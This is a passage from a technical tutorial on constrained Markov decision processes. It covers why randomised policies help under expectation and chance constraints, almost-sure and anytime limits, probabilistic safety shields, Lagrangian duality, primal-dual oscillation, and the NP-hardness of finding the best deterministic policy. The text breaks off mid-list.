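Predictability is a weakness if an opponent can exploit it. Szepesvári gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the loser of each round pays the winner one forint. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. If the player chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the opponent can play paper and win an average of a quarter of a forint per round. The player can avoid being exploited only by choosing all three with equal probability.

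The timing of the randomness matters here, even when it doesn't affect expected returns in an ordinary MDP. Suppose a guard can watch one of two gates each night, and an intruder observes the guard before choosing a gate for the following night. If the guard tosses a coin once and then always watches the same gate, the intruder soon learns which one to avoid. The intruder can also learn to predict a guard who alternates between the gates. If the guard tosses a new coin every night, the intruder has an even chance of meeting the guard, no matter how many nights the intruder has observed.

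This advantage disappears if the intruder can work out the coin tosses in advance, so a guard who uses a computer's random numbers must keep the seed secret until the patrols are over, even if an auditor needs it afterwards. The argument also applies only when someone reacts to the agent's policy. In a standard constrained MDP, the transition probabilities are fixed, so the agent gains nothing from being hard to predict.

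## What does a limit on average cost guarantee in a single run?

A standard constrained MDP limits an average over all runs. In the running example, three policies meet a floor of 12 on the second objective with an average of exactly 12, but their single runs differ widely. The first two draw a₁ with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4:

| Policy | Second return on a single run | Standard deviation | Runs below 12 |
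|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a₁ or a₂ once, then repeat it | 0 or 30 | 14.7 | 60% |
| Draw a₁ or a₂ afresh at every step | mostly between 8 and 16 | 3.4 | about half |
| Follow a suitable fixed schedule | exactly 12 | 0 | none |

The standard deviation measures how far runs typically stray from the average. Fresh draws reduce it, but about half the runs still fall below the floor because returns scatter almost evenly around 12. Only about 3% of runs return less than 6. All three policies satisfy an expectation constraint equally well.

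A limit on the average restricts how many runs can go badly. No run can return more than 30 on the second objective, so if more than 60% of runs returned nothing, the average would be below 12. The single draw reaches this 60% maximum. For costs that can't be negative, Markov's inequality gives a similar rule. If the average cost is at most d, then at most one run in k can cost kd or more. With an average limit of 5, for example, at most a quarter of runs can cost 20 or more. This guarantee helps little if one such run is a disaster. A limit on the average also permits frequent small violations, as 99% of runs could cost 1% more than the limit if the rest cost nothing.

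A deterministic policy can have the same problem if the environment is random. Suppose a robot must make two deliveries on a battery charge of 4 units. A slow delivery earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit. A fast delivery earns a reward of 3 and uses 1 unit in light traffic or 3 in heavy traffic, which are equally likely. Two fast deliveries use 4 units on average, so a robot that always goes fast meets an average limit of 4. But in a quarter of runs, traffic is heavy both times and the robot would need 6 units.

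### Four kinds of constraint

Let C be the total cost of a run, Cₜ the cost accumulated up to step t, and d the budget. The main kinds of constraint are:

| Constraint | Formula | Can randomness raise the best expected return? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[C] ≤ d | Yes |
| Chance | Pr(C > d) ≤ δ | Yes |
| Almost-sure | Pr(C ≤ d) = 1 | Not if the agent remembers its accumulated cost |
| Anytime | Pr(Cₜ ≤ d for every t) = 1 | Not if the agent remembers its accumulated cost |

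The almost-sure and anytime limits differ only if some costs are negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) uses refuelling as an example. Suppose a car starts with 50 litres in its tank, and its route requires burning 60 litres before it reaches a filling station, where the driver plans to buy 30. The total cost is 60 − 30 = 30 litres, which meets an almost-sure limit of 50. But the car would run out of fuel before it reached the station, so the plan breaks the anytime limit.

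In the robot example, an almost-sure limit of 4 units rules out always going fast. But if the robot can check its battery, it can make the first delivery fast and go fast again only if it has 3 units left. It then earns 6 after light traffic and 4 after heavy traffic, an average of 5, and never runs out.

Under a chance constraint that lets up to 10% of runs exceed the budget, the robot can go fast after heavy traffic with probability 0.4. It then exceeds the budget in ½ × 0.4 × ½ = 10% of runs and earns 5.4 on average. A robot with a deterministic policy must either always go fast after heavy traffic, which exceeds the budget in 25% of runs, or never do so, which earns only 5. Randomness helps because it lets the robot use the full 10% allowance without going over it.

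Chance constraints do not account for how badly a run fails. Suppose the agent in the running example must return at least 12 on the second objective in 90% of runs. Its best policy is to follow the schedule worth (18, 12) with probability 0.9 and otherwise repeat a₁, which raises its expected first return from 18 to 19.2. Repeating a₁ returns 0 on the second objective, but a run that returned slightly less than 12 would also count as a failure, so the agent has no reason to limit the shortfall.

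### Putting the accumulated cost into the state

Acting optimally under an almost-sure limit usually requires memory. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show this with a very small MDP in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. At each step the agent can go left, which earns 1 and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If no run may suffer more than 5 units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. A stationary policy can't do this because its choice doesn't depend on how many times the agent has already gone left. If it goes left with positive probability, it may do so six times in a row and exceed the limit, so the only feasible stationary policy always goes right and earns nothing.

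If the limit of 5 applies only to average damage, an optimal stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average return is 5, the same as that of the policy that counts. But damage exceeds 5 units in about a third of its runs and reaches at least 20 in about one in 38. The randomness makes up for the policy's lack of memory, but it also makes the damage unpredictable.

Tightening the average limit can reduce return without making every run safe. With an average limit of 1, the agent goes left with probability ½. Its average return falls from 5 to 1, but about 1.6% of its runs still exceed 5 units of damage. McMahan and Zhu prove that this approach can be arbitrarily bad.

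The solution in both papers is to put the accumulated cost into the state. (Castellano and colleagues use the remaining budget, which carries the same information.) For an anytime constraint, the construction has three steps:

1. Replace each state s by pairs (s, c), where c is the cost so far.
2. In each pair, remove every action that has any chance of pushing the accumulated cost above the budget.
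3. Maximise the expected reward in the MDP that remains, and treat a pair with no actions left as infinitely bad.

For an almost-sure constraint with negative costs, the agent checks the total only at the end of the run.

The new MDP has one reward and no constraint, so some deterministic policy is optimal. In the original MDP, this policy needs memory to keep track of the cost. McMahan and Zhu also give a direct argument. If a stochastic policy never breaks the limit, every action it might draw must be safe, since any chance of drawing an unsafe one would break the constraint. The agent can therefore replace each draw with whichever of these actions leads to the highest expected reward, without lowering its own expected reward.

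The third step is necessary because an action can be safe now but leave no safe action later. Suppose the robot starts with 3.9 units instead of 4. A fast first delivery can't exhaust the battery, but in heavy traffic it leaves 0.9 units, too few for any second delivery. The robot therefore has to start slowly, which leaves 2.9 units, so the second delivery must be slow too. Reducing the budget by 0.1 cuts the robot's average reward from 5 to 2. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best value can jump like this under anytime constraints, just as it did for deterministic policies under expectation constraints.

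Castellano and colleagues find the dead ends by calculating the smallest budget that makes each action safe:

k\*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k\*(s′, a′) ]

To calculate k\*, the agent assumes the worst possible outcome of its action, followed by its own most careful choice. It may take the action only if its remaining budget is at least k\*. Since k\* depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are, the agent can learn it from far fewer observations than it would need to find a near-optimal policy.

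The main weakness of almost-sure limits is that an outcome that violates the limit rules out an action even if its probability is one in a billion. If every action carries some tiny risk of disaster, no policy is feasible, and the designer has to limit the probability of disaster instead.

### What a shield can guarantee

A classical shield enforces an absolute limit. It blocks any action that might lead to a bad state, and never interferes with an agent that would have stayed safe anyway. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that shields can't always have both properties when the limit is a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

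Their proof uses an example in which the agent reaches s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In each state, it can take a safe action or one that always leads to disaster. The probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. An agent that takes the dangerous action in either state alone meets this limit, but one that takes it in both always ends in disaster.

Suppose an agent in s₁ is about to take the dangerous action. Whether its policy is safe depends on what it would have done in s₂, which the shield can't observe. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the dangerous action in s₂ to keep the average cost within the limit, even for an agent that would have been careful in s₁. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would have been careful in s₂.

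One way to resolve this is to design the shield for the worst case in the unseen branch. This guarantees the limit but blocks many harmless policies. Designing it for the best case allows every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones. Heck and colleagues propose dividing the allowed risk between the branches in advance, which is a better compromise. For example, the shield might let the agent take the dangerous action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂. Such a shield guarantees the limit and could not allow any further policy without breaking it.

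Many existing probabilistic shields take a simpler approach. They compare each action's risk with that of the safest available action and block it if the difference is too large. This doesn't guarantee any overall limit, because small risks can add up over a run. In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state in 24% of runs. With a limit of 20%, three shields performed as follows:

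| Shield | Share of the agent's actions allowed | Probability of a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 21% | 0% |
| Judges each action separately | 100% | 24% |
| Divides the risk, using logs of the agent's behaviour | 66% | 20% |

Heck and colleagues can also build the last kind of shield while the agent operates. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and relaxes after each run as far as the limit permits. It can't safely relax during a run. If it did so in the two-state example, it would allow the dangerous action in s₁ on runs that reached s₁ and in s₂ on runs that reached s₂, so every run could end in disaster.

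The guarantee is a chance constraint, so a drone whose probability of crashing is limited to 20% may still crash on its first flight. The guarantee also requires full knowledge of the MDP. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the agent doesn't know how its environment behaves. The method trains a deterministic policy and a model that predicts the next state. It uses the model's past errors to calculate a margin around each prediction that contains the true state with a chosen probability. If every state within these margins is safe for K steps, the method bounds the probability that a run of K steps becomes unsafe.

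### Judging each run, or judging the average

A more general principle explains which constraints reward randomness. Let G be the vector of returns from a single run, and let u be a utility function that turns such a vector into one number. The agent can maximise either of two quantities:

E[u(G)], the average utility of single runs

u(E[G]), the utility of the average run

If u is a weighted sum, the utility of the average outcome equals the average utility of single runs. Otherwise the two may favour different policies. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with a company that edits large numbers of videos every day and a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about its average power use and speed, so it should apply its utility function to the averages. The patient will never experience the average outcome, so the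 utility function should be applied to each possible outcome before averaging. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) likewise recommends the average utility of single runs when a user's utility comes from one execution of the policy.

For that criterion, a deterministic policy with memory is always enough. An agent with a stochastic policy could make all its random draws before the run, by choosing an action for every history that might arise, and then follow the resulting deterministic policy with memory. A stochastic policy is therefore a random choice among deterministic ones, and its average utility is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well as the stochastic policy.

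This argument fails for the utility of the average run, because one policy's strengths can offset another's weaknesses before u is applied. In the earlier fairness example, a coin toss used this effect to give two people equal expected returns. Mixing does not help with every nonlinear function, however. If a user cares only about the higher of two expected returns, the agent should pursue just one of them.

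An almost-sure or anytime constraint judges each run separately, because it amounts to giving infinitely negative utility to any run that breaks the limit. An expectation constraint limits an average. So does a chance constraint, because the share of runs that fail is the average of a number that is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. Suppose we instead subtract a fixed penalty from the robot's reward for each run that exceeds its budget. After heavy traffic, a second fast delivery earns 2 more than a slow one but fails half the time. The fast delivery is worth choosing if the penalty is below 4 and not if it is above 4, so the robot no longer gains anything from randomising.

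A problem may also call for more than one criterion. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share three tasks involving a toxic substance. Harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 a day from the most toxic task, which is acceptable on any one day but adds up to 525 over 30 days. Sharing the task with the next most skilled worker lowers that total, but exposes the second worker to a dangerous dose of 28 on each day spent on it. The average over many months also matters, because of chronic exposure. Mertens and colleagues argue that an employer has to consider all three timescales together, whereas existing methods optimise for only one.

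### When other possible runs affect the best action

An expectation constraint can also make an agent seem to act irrationally partway through a run. In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it later reaches, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, found that a constrained MDP can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle.

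Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. From the start, chance sends the agent with equal probability to region 1, where it has no choices, or to a state y, where it chooses between two other regions. It then stays in one region for ever:

| Region | How the agent gets there | Share of time in bad states | Reward per step |
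|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | Action a in y | 5% | 10 |
| 3 | Action b in y | 10% | 20 |

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. If the agent takes a, this share is ½ × 20% + ½ × 5% = 12.5%, which just meets the limit. If it takes b, the share is 15%, so it must always take a. If it had started in y, it could have taken b, which would have met the limit with a share of 10% and earned twice as much. An agent that reaches y therefore gives up half its reward because it might have entered region 1, even though it no longer can.

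Chong and colleagues show that a version of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes during the run. Region 1 exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points and is as likely as y, so the agent has to stay 7.5 points below the limit in y, which leaves 5%. Under this lower limit, a is optimal in y as well.

The same adjustment can make a limit absurdly loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. If they lose a lottery and don't buy a yacht, they are broke 20% of the time, which leaves 10 points unused. With a one in a hundred chance of winning, the unused allowance is worth 990 points to a winner, who can then squander everything without breaking the limit. (If the person may randomise, they could use up most of the allowance themselves after losing, by buying the yacht about half the time.)

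In *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) object that a safety guarantee shouldn't depend on past outcomes. They treat the percentages in Haviv's example as probabilities of reaching an unsafe state, and use an algorithm that gives each state its own penalty for breaking the constraint. The algorithm chooses b in y regardless of where the run started. This restores Bellman's principle, but by their figures it makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the original start 0.15, above the limit of 0.125.

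Haviv's remedy is a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one. Any policy that meets this constraint from the start also meets it from every state it reaches. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* proves that if any policy meets the limit, some stationary policy comes as close as desired to the best average reward. The agent doesn't need to track the cost it has accumulated, as it would under a limit on total cost. In the one-state example, drawing a₂ with probability 0.4 at every step gives a long-run average of 1.2 on the second objective with probability one, by the law of large numbers. Drawing a₁ or a₂ once before the run and repeating it gives an average of either 0 or 3.

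In Haviv's example, however, no policy meets the sample-path constraint, because half of all runs enter region 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the agent can control. If the 12.5% limit applies only to regions 2 and 3, b is the best action wherever the run starts.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. If it sets a standard for the agent's own choices, bad luck in other runs shouldn't count against those choices. But if a hospital has a fixed budget for all its patients, those whose treatment it can't change still use up money, so the others have to receive cheaper care. An agent that tracks its accumulated cost also changes its behaviour after bad luck, but it responds to costs from its own run, whereas the agent in y has to compensate for costs that occur only in other runs.

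## How do Lagrangian methods satisfy constraints, and where does randomness enter?

A linear program finds the best policy under an expectation constraint, but it needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every pair of state and action. A robot that learns from camera images has neither a model of its environment nor a list of its states. Most learning methods therefore subtract a penalty for breaking the constraint from the reward, which leaves an ordinary MDP with a single reward. This works well for finding the best achievable return, but it is less reliable for finding a policy that achieves it, because a constrained MDP often requires a random policy, while an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

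### The Lagrangian and its dual

With one constraint, V₁(π) ≥ θ, the Lagrangian of a policy π is

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λ (V₁(π) − θ)

The number λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. L falls by λ for each unit a policy is below the threshold and rises by λ for each unit it is above it. The term λθ is the same for every policy, so maximising L at a fixed λ means maximising the expected return from the single reward r₀ + λr₁. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and adds its own term to L.

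In the running example, the three actions then earn 3, 3λ and 1 + λ per step. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 12, the highest value of the Lagrangian is

d(λ) = 10 × max(3, 3λ, 1 + λ) − 12λ

This is the dual function, which equals 30 at λ = 0, 24 at λ = 0.5, 18 at λ = 1 and 36 at λ = 2. Each value is an upper bound on V₀ for policies that satisfy the constraint. Such a policy has V₁ ≥ θ, so its Lagrangian is at least V₀, and d(λ) is at least as large as any policy's Lagrangian.

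The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound. Here that is λ = 1, which gives a bound of 18. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the true constrained optimum. An agent that may randomise can earn 18, so its duality gap is zero.

### Why randomness closes the gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a discounted constrained MDP has zero duality gap for stochastic policies if the rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin (Slater's condition). Because returns are not a concave function of the action probabilities, the proof works with occupancy measures instead, which form a convex set.

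Let P(θ) be the best first return that any policy can achieve at threshold θ. Because we can average occupancy measures, the graph of P never dips below a straight line between two of its points, as we saw earlier. At any threshold short of the largest achievable one, such a graph has a line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of that line −λ. Every policy π meets the threshold V₁(π), so

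V₀(π) ≤ P(V₁(π)) ≤ P(θ) − λ (V₁(π) − θ)

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ) ≤ P(θ) for every policy. So d(λ) can't exceed P(θ), and since it can't be lower either, the two are equal.

The slope also shows that the multiplier is the amount of first return the agent gives up for each unit increase in the threshold. In the running example, P(θ) = 30 − θ, so the multiplier is 1 at every threshold between 0 and 30.

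Slater's condition keeps the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ\* finite. Suppose some policy exceeds the threshold by ζ > 0 and has a return of v on the first objective. Its Lagrangian at λ\* is v + λ\*ζ, which can't exceed P(θ), so λ\* is at most (P(θ) − v)/ζ. For example, repeating a₂ exceeds the threshold of 12 by 18 and has a return of 0 on the first objective, so λ\* is at most (18 − 0)/18 = 1. A learning method can use such a bound to limit the range of multipliers it searches.

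Paternain and colleagues show that if a neural network represents the policy, the loss is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's error in imitating an arbitrary stochastic policy. They also point out that many networks used in practice output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't, for example, divide its probability between swerving left and swerving right without also giving much of it to driving straight. So ε may be large where the best policy needs to mix two different actions.

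The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed, even if they are unknown. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can take any value in a range and the agent plans for the worst case. Even stochastic stationary policies leave a positive gap, which disappears when the range is reduced to a single value. Drawing a policy at random before the run would close the gap, because the worst case of an average is never below the average of the worst cases.

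### The gap for deterministic policies

Restricting the agent to deterministic policies doesn't change the dual function, because for any fixed multiplier the agent faces an ordinary MDP, and a finite MDP has an optimal stationary deterministic policy. The lowest bound in the running example is therefore still 18. But the only feasible stationary deterministic policy repeats a₂ and earns 0, so the duality gap is 18.

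The same reasoning applies to every finite MDP. The lowest bound equals the stochastic optimum, so the duality gap for stationary deterministic policies is the return that the agent loses by not randomising. In the earlier table, the losses of 12 at a threshold of 8 and 10 at a threshold of 20 are duality gaps. The gap is zero only when some deterministic policy achieves the stochastic optimum, as at thresholds of 0 and 30.

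The proof fails for stationary deterministic policies because it averages occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of these policies are corners of the polytope, and the average of two different corners isn't a corner. In an atomless MDP, however, deterministic policies achieve a convex set of value vectors, and Rozada and colleagues use this to prove that the gap is zero for deterministic policies too.

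### The right price is not enough

Suppose the agent in the running example already knows that the optimal Lagrange multiplier is 1. Actions a₁ and a₂ then both earn 3 per step, and a₃ earns 2. Always taking a₁, always taking a₂ and every mixture of the two give the same Lagrangian, 18, so a program that solves the MDP may return any of them. Always taking a₁ misses the threshold by 12, while always taking a₂ exceeds it by 18 but earns nothing on the first objective.

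Szepesvári gives a general argument that this problem is unavoidable. With the Lagrange multiplier fixed at its optimal value, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic solution. But in some constrained MDPs every deterministic policy is suboptimal, so solving the ordinary MDP may not solve the constrained one. The optimal stochastic policy does maximise the Lagrangian, but so do infinitely many other policies, including deterministic ones.

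What singles out the right policy is how it fares when the price changes. Rock-paper-scissors is similar, since every strategy breaks even against a uniform opponent, but only the uniform strategy still does so after the opponent adapts. In the running example, the Lagrangians are:

| Policy | Lagrangian | Lowest value over all λ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a₁ | 30 − 12λ | no lower limit |
| Repeat a₂ | 18λ | 0 |
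| Choose a₁ with probability 0.6, otherwise a₂ | 18 | 18 |

An opponent who sets the price could raise it against the first policy and lower it against the second. Neither change affects the third.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem in which the optimal Lagrange multipliers do not help to choose a policy. An agent moves among three regions. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of these it may stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and a third in R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. The Lagrangian method instead maximises a weighted reward, in which time in R₀ has weight 1 and time in R₁ and R₂ is weighted by their multipliers. If both multipliers are below 1, the best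 policy for this reward spends half its time in R₀, which leaves less than a third for at least one of the other regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the best policy stays in one region forever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal for the weighted reward, including those that never visit R₂.

### How learning swings between policies

In practice the agent has to learn the price as well. A basic method, dual descent, repeats three steps:

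1. Find the best policy for the current price.
2. Measure how far its second return is above or below the threshold.
3. Change the price to λ − η(V₁ − θ), or to 0 if that would be negative, where η is a small step size.

With η = 0.01 and a starting price of 0, the agent in the running example repeats a₁ for nine rounds while the price climbs to 1.08. From then on it goes through a cycle of five rounds:

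| Price λ | Best policy | Second return minus 12 | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | Repeat a₂ | +18 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | Repeat a₁ | −12 | 1.02 |
| 1.02 | Repeat a₂ | +18 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | Repeat a₁ | −12 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | Repeat a₁ | −12 | 1.08 |

A smaller step size keeps the Lagrange multiplier closer to 1, but the policy still jumps between extremes. Whenever training stops, the final policy either breaks the constraint or is far too cautious. Paternain and colleagues prove that dual descent converges in the value of the dual function, which approaches the constrained optimum even while the policies keep alternating.

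Many methods, called primal-dual methods, alternate between small steps that improve the policy and small steps that adjust the multiplier, instead of solving the MDP afresh for each multiplier. The policy then changes gradually, but it can still overshoot. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the first action costs 1 and the agent must take it at least half the time. When the policy changed quickly and the multiplier slowly, the probability of the first action kept swinging between 0 and 1. When the multiplier changed quickly and the policy slowly, the probability settled at ½, though only after many oscillations. A fast multiplier rises as soon as the policy takes the first action too rarely and drops as soon as the policy takes it more often than required, so it pushes a slow policy back towards the threshold.

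In almost all the two-timescale learning papers Szepesvári had seen, the Lagrange multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. This lets a designer update the policy with any existing method for ordinary MDPs, but it causes the oscillation.

### Averaging the policies

Over a whole cycle, the agent chooses a₁ in three rounds out of five and a₂ in two, which matches the optimal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The frequencies must match because the Lagrange multiplier can return to its starting value only if the shortfalls and surpluses cancel.

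An agent can therefore save the policy from every round of training and draw one at random before each run. Researchers have proved for a range of primal-dual methods, usually assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition, that after enough rounds this mixture policy earns within ε of the constrained optimum and misses each threshold by at most ε. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the agent has to store all the policies and that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. The policy it draws may break the constraint badly, as six draws in ten do in the running example.

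Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show how fast an agent can learn with such mixtures when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, it needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the optimum while exceeding the cost limit by at most ε. This is as few as it would need without a constraint. To keep the expected cost strictly within the limit, the method uses a slightly tighter limit. This takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the margin in Slater's condition, so halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes.

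How one counts violations during training also matters. Liu and colleagues add up the amounts by which each episode's expected cost is above or below the limit, and count a violation only if the total is positive, so cautious episodes can cancel unsafe ones. By this measure the five-round cycle has no violation, because its two surpluses of 18 cancel its three shortfalls of 12. A stricter measure, used by some other researchers, adds up only the shortfalls and gives 36.

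*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) extends the theory to rewards that change from one episode to the next. The zero-gap theorem doesn't apply directly because the problem is no longer fixed, so the algorithm regularises the update of the Lagrange multiplier instead. Over K episodes, the bounds on total lost reward and total constraint violation both grow in proportion to √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bounds on the averages per episode.

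In principle, the agent doesn't have to store a mixture, because some single stationary policy has the same returns. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies this fact to the policies from all its training episodes. But finding that single policy is hard. Averaging the action probabilities can fail, as in the example where half the runs ended in the bad state B, and averaging neural network weights is no safer. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues regard finding a compact description of the average policy as a difficult problem in itself.

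### Making the last policy converge

Another remedy is to change the problem slightly so that each value of the Lagrange multiplier has only one best policy. The usual way is to give the agent a small bonus for randomness. If it takes action a with probability p(a), the bonus per step is τ times the entropy −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In the one-state example, the best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where the reward includes the multiplier term.

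With τ = 0.1, raising the Lagrange multiplier from 0.95 to 1.05 moves the probability of a₂ smoothly from 18% to 82%, where previously it jumped from 0% to 100%. At a multiplier of about 0.987, the agent chooses a₁ and a₂ with probabilities very close to 60% and 40%. Given this multiplier, a program can recover the right policy by solving the modified MDP.

The bonus also distorts the solution. With τ = 1, an agent that exactly meets the threshold spends about 16% of its time on a₃ and scores only 16.4 on the first objective. A smaller τ reduces this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to the Lagrange multiplier, so the multiplier has to change in smaller steps and learning takes longer.

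*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proved the first convergence rates for the policies themselves when a method updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. Its RPG-PD method combines the entropy bonus with a penalty on large multipliers. Its OPG-PD method uses "optimistic" gradient steps and converges much faster in theory, but Lu and colleagues note that its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

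Lu and colleagues also use an entropy bonus and a penalty on large prices. Their method alternates between policy steps and price steps, then fixes the final price and solves the modified MDP once more to obtain the policy that the agent will use. They count how many policy gradients a method has to compute to bring both the loss of reward and the constraint violation down to about ε:

| Method | Gradients needed, without logarithmic factors | Factor when ε halves | Must every state be a possible start? |
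|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | 64 | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, solving the MDP accurately at each price | 1/ε² | 4 | No |
| The same with one policy step per price | 1/ε⁵ | 32 | No |
| The same with one policy step per price and a good first policy | 1/ε^3.5 | about 11 | No |

The requirement in the last column rules out a robot that always starts from the same dock. The theory for RPG-PD also covers only one constraint, while Lu and colleagues allow several. Their rates assume Slater's condition and, in the simplest version, that each policy's values are known exactly. They extend the rate of 1/ε^3.5 to large problems, but only if a linear function of known features can predict the policies' values very accurately.

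On a small test problem with two actions, Lu and colleagues found that a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating while theirs converged to the constrained optimum. Their method produces a single stationary stochastic policy that satisfies the constraint to within ε, not just on average over a collection of policies. The constraint still limits only the policy's expected return. Montenegro and colleagues regularise only the Lagrange multiplier in their method, C-PG, which handles continuous states and several constraints.

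### Carrying the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the swings instead of suppressing them. They add the Lagrange multiplier to the agent's state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every value of the multiplier, which is an ordinary learning problem because the multiplier stays fixed each time. After training, the agent follows the policy for the current multiplier and updates the multiplier after every set number of steps. It raises the multiplier if it collected too little of the constrained reward and lowers it if it collected more than enough.

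As long as the Lagrange multiplier stays above zero, it measures the accumulated shortfall. When the agent falls behind on a constraint, it switches to a policy that makes up the shortfall, much as under Ross's steering policy. The policies it switches between can all be deterministic. In the example with three regions, the agent either always stayed in R₁ or always left it, depending on the multiplier, yet spent a third of its time there in the long run.

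If some policy exceeds every threshold, the rewards are bounded, and the rewards in each period give an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average, then the long-run average of every constrained reward meets its threshold with probability one. This guarantee applies to individual runs, unlike a limit on the expected average. The expected average of the main reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible difference between a constrained reward and its threshold in a single step.

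It doesn't cover discounted totals. Suppose the agent in the running example updates its price after every step, with η = 0.1, a starting price of 0 and a threshold of 1.2 per step. It takes a₁ nine times before it first takes a₂, then follows the five-step pattern from the earlier table. Its second reward averages exactly 1.2 per step in the long run, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted total is only about 5.1, far below 12, because discounting gives the initial shortfall a large weight.

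Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. An ordinary primal-dual method can also meet constraints on average if it keeps learning while it acts, but it has to relearn its policy whenever a change in the multipliers requires a switch. In the three-region example, the multiplier for R₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of experience, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The shortfall kept growing in the meantime, whereas an agent that has already learned a policy for every multiplier value can switch at once.

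### Language models as constrained policies

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies the same framework to language models, which sample their outputs. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The model is a policy that gives a probability to each possible next token. Each of several costs represents a different kind of harm, and its expected discounted total must stay within a budget.

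Chen and colleagues use texts labelled safe or unsafe to learn a polytope of safe internal representations, and leave the model's weights unchanged rather than training it against these budgets with multipliers. They contrast their approach with training methods that balance helpfulness against safety, which require expensive relabelling of data and retraining. If the representation leaves the polytope during generation, the method moves it back inside before the model produces the next token. This check applies to every token of each text, whereas the budgets limit an average over sampled texts.

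## How hard is it to compute the best deterministic policy under a constraint?

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and allows randomness, linear programming can find the best policy under an expectation constraint in polynomial time. No known method can find the best deterministic policy in polynomial time for every MDP. Eugene Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that the deterministic problem is NP-hard.

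The linear program fails because a threshold cuts through the polytope of occupancy measures, whose original corners are the stationary deterministic policies. The cut creates new corners, such as the policy with value (18, 12) in the running example, and these are usually stochastic. The best stationary deterministic policy is one of the original corners that satisfy the threshold. But linear constraints can't restrict the solver to original corners, because if two corners satisfy a linear constraint, so does every mixture of them.

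### A tour through every node

The proof turns a famous hard problem into a constrained MDP. Take a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed tour along the arrows that visits every node exactly once. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a graph has one, and such a method would also solve every other problem in the large class NP. The version of the proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* builds the MDP as follows:

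1. Each of the graph's N nodes becomes a state.
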